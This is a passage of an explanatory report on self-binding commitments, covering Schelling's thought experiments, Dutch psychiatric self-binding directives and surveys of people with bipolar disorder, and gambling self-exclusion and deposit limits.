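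But Schelling came to doubt that even Ahab's case was easy. If he were Ahab, he would thank the sailors afterwards, but thanks given after the pain is over don't prove that the pain was worth it. If he then heard that his other leg needed the same treatment, he might want to take his thanks back. It is also easy to be brave while calm. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling remembers deciding as a boy to sleep with one blanket too few, to toughen himself for the Antarctic. He made this decision every evening while he was warm, then woke up cold in the night and cursed himself for it.

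The later self may also know more than the earlier one. A smoker who has arranged to pay a penalty for smoking may learn that she is terminally ill and no longer has a reason to abstain. The earlier self may have agreed under pressure. Schelling describes a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. If courts enforced such commitments, employers, parole boards and spouses might start demanding them.

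Schelling concluded that he had no way to weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life, and that in holding Ahab down he would just be taking sides. Both selves may be authentic, in which case the helper is deciding how much to give each of two people with opposite needs. This report's test of endorsement gives a firmer answer, since Ahab would presumably choose the iron if he calmly considered his whole life. But the helper has to guess what Ahab would choose, and helpers have their own interests. Schelling admits, for example, that since he quit smoking he has preferred that other people not smoke near him.

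Doctors often ask whether a patient has mental capacity rather than which of her wishes is wiser. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) define mental capacity as the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's own fundamental values and preferences. If the patient has capacity, her doctors follow her current wishes, even foolish ones, but if she has lost it, they can consider what she wanted before.

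This test suits illness much better than ordinary temptation. Schelling stresses that Ahab knew exactly what was happening until the iron touched him, so under it the sailors should probably have let him go. The woman who wants her phone back and a smoker outside a bar also have capacity, so a friend who went by capacity alone would have to give them the phone and the cigarettes.

### Why courts don't enforce vows

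When a person asks others to restrain her and later objects, courts have mostly sided with the later wish. In America, as Schelling describes the law, a woman can't authorise the staff of a weight-loss camp to hold her there when she asks to leave. She can make their payment depend on her staying, but they can't stop her from leaving, and she can't sue them afterwards for letting her go. A promise binds her legally only if she makes it to someone else. A man who wants strict discipline can enlist in the army, but the army can hold him to his contract only because it has its own interest in his staying.

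A commitment is easier to enforce when someone else has an interest in it, because that person will complain if it is broken. A lender will complain if a borrower doesn't repay a loan, but nobody has a reason to complain when a man breaks his vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. The state could reward informers, but that would treat a broken resolution much like a crime, which Schelling considers a drawback.

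Schelling considers some stranger arrangements, such as a permanent warrant for the police to search one's home for cigarettes, or number plates that bar a driver from the road at night. In another, a man agrees to stay in a cell until he is sober. If he screams to be let out, an inspector checks why, and ignores him if he only wants a drink. Schelling doesn't know whether such powers would do more good than harm. He favours cautious experiments, and thinks the arrangements are least dangerous when the government doesn't enforce them.

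By 1982, lawyers had given serious attention to a proposal to let psychiatric patients authorise their own future commitment to hospital.

### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

A self-binding directive is an advance instruction asking others to override one's refusal of treatment during a foreseen episode of illness. It is most useful in conditions such as bipolar disorder, in which people are well for long periods but have episodes of depression or of mania, a state of extreme energy and confidence. For example, a woman might give away her savings and quarrel with her employer whenever she is manic, but feel too well to see a doctor. Doctors can usually treat her against her will only if she is at risk of serious harm, and by then she may have lost the money and the job.

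Few countries let her arrange for earlier treatment. Scholten and colleagues explain that in Germany, advance directives are legally binding, but doctors can override a patient's present refusal only if she meets the ordinary criteria for involuntary treatment. In England and Wales, she can ask in advance for an assessment when certain symptoms appear, but two doctors and a specialist social worker still have to agree that she needs to be in hospital. The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, which Berghmans and van der Zanden, in *Choosing to limit choice*, describe, and new rules came into force in 2020. A Dutch directive works as follows:

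1. While she is well, the woman writes the directive together with the professional who treats her. She must be at least 16, and an independent doctor has to assess whether she has capacity.
2. She describes the circumstances in which she wants treatment even if she refuses it. She also has to specify the treatment, the longest time it may last and the conditions for stopping it.
3. When she becomes ill, somebody has to notice that these circumstances have arisen. This may be a partner, relative or friend who knows her early warning signs.
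4. A court decides whether to authorise the treatment.

A patient's refusal of treatment during an episode doesn't by itself cancel her directive, because she wrote it so that others would overrule that refusal. She can revise it once she is well again. One patient in a Dutch study added to hers after each episode, as she learned which drugs suited her.

*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven patients with directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient said that without a directive, doctors could never have admitted her in time, because she didn't become dangerous enough. Under the ordinary rules, as *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* explains, a judge must find that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that treatment is proportionate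 to the risk and a last resort. A directive lets the patient set her own, earlier threshold for harm.

Dutch patients can commit themselves to future treatment more securely than they can refuse it in advance. Doctors can override an advance refusal if the patient meets the legal criteria for compulsory care, as *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains.

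Early treatment is hard to reconcile with the capacity test. Scholten and colleagues hold that nobody may override a refusal by a patient who has capacity, but a patient may still have capacity when the first warning signs appear. If doctors wait until she has clearly lost it, they may be too late to save her job. Some writers would therefore apply the directive whether or not she has capacity. Others would give priority to her long-term values, act on the level of risk, or treat capacity as a matter of degree.

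### How far the Dutch scheme is used

Dutch courts issued 15,655 authorisations for compulsory care in 2023, according to Dwang in de zorg's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (2024), an official monitoring report. Only about three a month, or roughly one in 430, were based on a self-binding directive, up from about two a month.

Some directives work without a court, so this slightly understates how useful they are. A relative or doctor can remind the patient of what she wrote and persuade her to accept treatment voluntarily. The policy expert told van Melle and colleagues that for some people, just having a directive was enough to keep them in treatment as outpatients. But very few people have written one. Many professionals have never heard of directives, and others think they take too much work.

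The procedure is also slow. Mania can develop within days, but Scholten and colleagues report that authorisation can take more than four weeks. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but authorisation still took longer than the three days it was supposed to. In another case, a patient had asked for medication immediately on admission but waited a week for it because her outpatient team hadn't told the ward about her directive.

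People also disagree about whether it is time to act on a directive. One directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and the patient who wrote it found it hard to say where normal excitement ends. Another patient's sister rang the clinic to report a relapse. The staff said they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

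Van Melle and colleagues support a quicker procedure, in which the psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours. The problem extends beyond directives. The official evaluation of the compulsory care laws, quoted in a parliamentary paper in Officiële bekendmakingen, concluded that they had largely failed to be accessible and workable. A bill described on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation website, would change the tools the law uses to give patients more say.

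### What people with bipolar disorder think

The largest survey of patients' views began in the UK in 2017, when the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were ambivalent and 10% were against it. Slightly fewer, 69%, were in favour of having such a clause in their own directive, as Van Melle and colleagues report.

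Gergel and colleagues then studied the reasons that 565 of the participants gave. In this smaller group, 82% were in favour, a figure that is high partly because ambivalent people were less likely to give reasons. Many people gave more than one reason.

| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts one's thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
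| Thinking can be valid during illness | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical problems in writing or using a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Harm to rights, autonomy or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Supporters mostly described illness as a clear change that left them unable to decide well. Some wrote that they wanted to die when depressed and were later grateful to be alive. One said that giving staff permission to detain her "gives back the power to me". Only 13% of supporters mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment sooner, although writers on the subject usually defend directives on those grounds.

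Opponents often denied that a change of mind shows impaired judgment. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state and did far more damage when depressed, but expected psychiatrists to insist on treating both. Another had a controlling family and feared being bound to a plan forever. A smaller share of opponents than supporters had been formally detained (25% compared with 36%), so opposition didn't come mainly from the people with the most experience of compulsion.

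These figures are weaker evidence for compulsory treatment than they look. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, even counting carers, and those interested in advance planning were probably more likely to do so. The question began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. It then asked whether an advance care plan should stand even if its writer no longer agreed with it during an episode, without mentioning hospital or force. Such a plan could also be a request to stay at home, and at least one opponent, worried about dangerous patients who had asked not to go to hospital, seems to have read it that way.

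Even so, the survey poses a problem for the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment. Many of the people the committee aims to protect want to be able to request such treatment in advance. The minority who object needn't write a directive, as long as nobody pressures them to.

Research teams from Germany, Britain and the Netherlands later compared their findings and concluded that the benefits of self-binding directives clearly outweigh the risks (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). The patients, relatives and professionals they studied worried about outdated instructions and slow courts. They seldom raised the deeper objections that philosophers discuss, such as whether the patient who wrote the directive is still the same person. But this research mostly recorded opinions, and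 van Melle studied only patients who had directives, which left out people who had decided against one. Scholten and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatric advance directives reduce involuntary admissions, but it concerns such directives in general rather than self-binding ones. A trial is needed to show whether patients with self-binding directives keep more of their jobs, savings and relationships.

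### Gamblers who ask to be refused

Schelling describes a man who goes into a casino for a little sociable gambling, loses more than he intended, bets more to win it back and leaves with nothing. Such a man could use self-exclusion, which means asking a casino or betting site to bar him for a set period. Or he could set a limit in advance on what he can deposit or lose in a week. Exclusion suits someone who endorses not gambling at all, while a limit lets someone who endorses gambling a little do so freely up to that amount.

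A casino has to recognise this man, which Schelling imagined it might do with a circulated photograph, and a betting site only has to add up his losses. Nobody has to assess his state of mind. But the casino profits when it fails to spot him and takes bets it is supposed to refuse. A regulator could make it refund his losses, but if he could keep his winnings, he would have a good reason to sneak in. Cancelling his winnings as well would remove the temptation for both him and the casino.

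A gambler who excludes himself from one casino can still go to another, and one who reaches his limit on a betting site can open an account with a different site or borrow his brother's. Researchers therefore learn little about whether exclusion works from the number of people who sign up, or from a fall in what those people lose to one company. They would have to add up the losses everywhere. They would also need a comparison group, because people tend to exclude themselves after a terrible month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway.

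Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues (2023), in *Hard vs. soft commitments*, compared the two kinds of commitment in a sample of French gamblers. A soft commitment might be a limit that a gambler can override after a warning, and a hard one might be a deposit that he forfeits if he goes over. In Malawi, an appointment did more than the threat of losing a deposit to get men tested for HIV. That threat may deter a gambler who is already chasing his losses even less, because the forfeit is one more loss to win back. Blocking his account avoids this problem, since he has nothing to forfeit.

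Voluntary schemes miss people who don't expect to need them. Most borrowers in the Mexican pawnshop trial, for example, turned down a payment schedule that would have saved them money on average. That is an argument for making gambling limits compulsory. But almost all borrowers want their gold back, whereas some gamblers are content with what they spend. A limit low enough to protect poor gamblers would also restrict rich ones. A compulsory limit would be self-binding only for people who wanted it for themselves. Schelling raises this possibility when he asks whether a majority may outlaw cigarettes to discipline themselves rather than others.

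A compromise would be to make every gambler set a limit but let them choose the amount. This would help people who had never got round to setting one, but overconfident gamblers would probably set theirs too high, just as John's savers chose penalties that were too low. A voluntary ban would also stop people from switching companies if every company had to check the same list, so compulsion isn't needed for that purpose.

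### What makes outside enforcement workable

Gambling bans tend to fail because an excluded man can gamble elsewhere, even though anyone can check whether he is sitting at a particular roulette table. Psychiatric directives don't have this problem, since a patient on a locked ward can't leave, but they tend to fail because people may disagree about whether she should be there.

A directive is easier to apply when other people can observe its trigger. Van Melle and colleagues describe one that calls for immediate admission if the patient develops manic symptoms or reduces or stops her medication. Staff may disagree about the symptoms, but they can find out whether she has stopped taking her tablets. Even a precise trigger can occur when the patient is well. If she names three nights without sleep, a new baby could cause them, so somebody still has to confirm that she is ill.

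A suitable enforcer is hard to find. Schelling wanted one with a reason to act, but someone who gains from the outcome may act for the wrong reasons. An informer who collects a reward is too keen to find a violation, while a casino has little wish to find one because it profits from gambling. The Dutch scheme divides the work among a relative who cares about the patient and can raise the alarm, an independent doctor who has assessed her capacity beforehand, and a judge who makes the decision. Involving more people reduces the risk of abuse but makes delay more likely.

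The person who is bound also needs a way out that is slower than the impulse. Schelling points out that waiting periods, such as those for marriage, stop people from acting on a mood that passes before the wait is over. A gambler's request to leave an exclusion list could take effect after a month, by which time he will either have forgotten about it or have a better reason than one bad evening. Waiting is less effective against mania, which can last for weeks. A manic patient has to recover her capacity before she can rewrite her directive, and the maximum duration she chose protects her if her doctors are slow to agree that she has recovered.

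Emergencies can't wait a month. A man who has given up his car keys may need to drive his child to hospital, and the friend holding them has to tell a real emergency from an excuse. The friend's job is like that of Schelling's inspector outside the cell, who only has to judge whether the prisoner is shouting about a drink or a fire, not whether he deserves the drink.
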